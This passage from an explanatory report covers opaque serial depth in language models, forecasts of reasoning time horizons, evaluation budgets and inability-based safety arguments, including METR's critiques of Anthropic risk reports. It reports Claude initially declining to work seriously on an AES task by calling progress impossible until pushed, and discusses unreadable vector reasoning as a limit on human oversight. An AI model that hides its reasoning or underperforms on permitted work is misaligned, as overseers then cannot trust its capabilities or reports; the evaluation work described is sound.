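| Transformer whose notes are vectors that people can't read | C × L × (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No limit in terms of L, D and T |

A chain of thought of 1,000 readable tokens does not change the opaque depth, but a chain of 1,000 unreadable vectors multiplies it by about 1,000. A looped transformer multiplies the depth of its repeated block by the number of loops.

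The result depends on what counts as readable. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied a Google model that starts with a block of random tokens and refines them all at once, up to 48 times. Between refinements it passes along both tokens and vectors. If people can't read these intermediate states, the model's depth is at most 608,016, or 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they can, it is at most 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. The researchers found that they could reduce each vector to its eight most likely tokens without hurting the model's performance, and that many of the likeliest tokens were guesses at the final text. The lower figure is therefore reasonable for this model, though developers might train a later one differently. The higher figure is a worst case that assumes all 48 refinements, and the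 model usually stops after 12 to 16.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific rule for deciding which intermediate results are readable. A result counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating text or other material that people understand, if its possible values still come from that training, and if developers haven't turned them into a code for some other kind of data. Anyone who knows the model's design and training plan can apply this rule before training begins. The disadvantage is that results still count as readable if they gradually turn into gibberish during training.

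For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4 × log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 80 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and a text of 256,000 tokens has a depth of about 80 × (52 + 18 + 17) = 6,960. By this measure, no open-weight model with a readable chain of thought exceeds 17,000, and depth has grown slowly over the years. The researchers think that GPT-6 Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models, but the company hasn't published enough to settle this.

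A depth figure alone is a poor guide to what a model can do. Merging a thousand cup shuffles takes only ten rounds, so a limit of several thousand operations allows many difficult tasks, although a real model uses most of those operations to multiply matrices. The measure can also give odd results. The program's bound is 21,235 for a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights, but 13,750 for a larger one. Sheffield and colleagues consider DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure a flaw in their definition, because it comes from long sequences of operations that each take very little compute.

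The measure is most useful to forecasters as a warning that trends seen in older designs may no longer hold if a new design multiplies the depth.

### Extrapolated time horizons

Forecasters can also extrapolate measured ability. If the trend that Ward and colleagues found continues, the time horizon without a chain of thought will grow from GPT-5.5's three minutes to about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. The corresponding forecasts are about 3,700 and 12,000 tokens when the horizon is measured by how many tokens the reasoning model o3-mini needs.

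These forecasts are very uncertain, because the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days. At the central estimate of 373 days, the horizon would become about four times as long between 2028 and 2030. At the slowest rate it would only double, and at the fastest it would grow about 21-fold. Ward and colleagues calculate that even at the slowest rate, the horizon would reach almost ten minutes by 2030.

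GPT-6 Astra may already be ahead of the forecast. The best guess for its horizon, 15 to 40 minutes, is well above the forecast for 2028 and includes the forecast for 2030. That guess is imprecise, and one model above the forecast doesn't prove the trend has changed, but it would be unwise to assume these levels are still years away.

Even an accurate forecast of 25 minutes would be an average over many kinds of task, so it wouldn't reveal whether a model could find a flaw in a particular cipher.

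### What an evaluation should fix and report

What a model can compute depends on its budget, so a claim that it can't do something is incomplete unless it specifies the budget. Evaluators should fix and report at least the step budget, the tools and the number of attempts.

The number of reasoning steps a model is allowed can decide the result. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that the early version of o1-preview they tested had a cap on its reasoning tokens, which may have lowered its scores. That model cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $0.44 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testing a model at several step budgets would show whether its score is still rising at the largest one, in which case the evaluation has not reached the model's limit.

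Tools matter as much. To find the attack on HAWK, several copies of Mythos exchanged messages, ran programs, used algebra software and read published research. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. A test of a single copy without tools might have missed the attack. Evaluators should test models with the tools that a capable user would have, and ideally without them as well, to show how much the tools contribute.

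The number of attempts matters because an attacker may need only one success. Suppose a model fails at a dangerous task in all of 100 independent attempts. Its true chance of success could still be 3%, because

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

so a model with that chance would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. An attacker who then made another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators should therefore report how high a success rate their failures rule out, and compare their number of attempts with what an attacker could afford.

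Making many attempts helps an attacker only if they can recognize a success. Anthropic could easily check the attack on HAWK by running it from beginning to end. Mythos discovered the attack on weakened AES in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

A prompt can also hide an ability that a model has. Claude at first wouldn't work seriously on AES, claiming that it was impossible to improve on existing attacks. It made progress after the researcher told it, in effect, to stop looking for easy results and aim for something worth publishing. An evaluator who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded that Claude couldn't do the task, when it hadn't seriously tried.

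### Safety arguments based on inability

A developer can argue that a model is safe to release because it can't cause unacceptable harm, whether it acts on its own or somebody misuses it. To support this, the developer has to show which abilities the harm requires, that the model lacks at least one of them under realistic budgets, and that users won't get much more out of it than the testers did. Complexity theory can help when the required computation is far too large at the actual input size, as with the weakened AES, but for most harms the evidence has to come from tests.

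Anthropic has argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) was low. METR's best guess, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

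METR had also criticized an earlier report. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. METR was criticizing the argument, so the risk may still have been very low.

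An argument from inability can be correct when it is made and soon become wrong. Suppose a developer judges that a harm requires four times a model's current time horizon without a chain of thought. That margin would last about two years at the central doubling time, and 11 months or almost four years at the ends of the interval. A single new model can also eliminate the margin, since the best guess for Astra's horizon is between five and 13 times GPT-5.5's. A developer who relies on inability should therefore state the size of the margin and repeat the tests for every new model and whenever users gain better tools or larger budgets.
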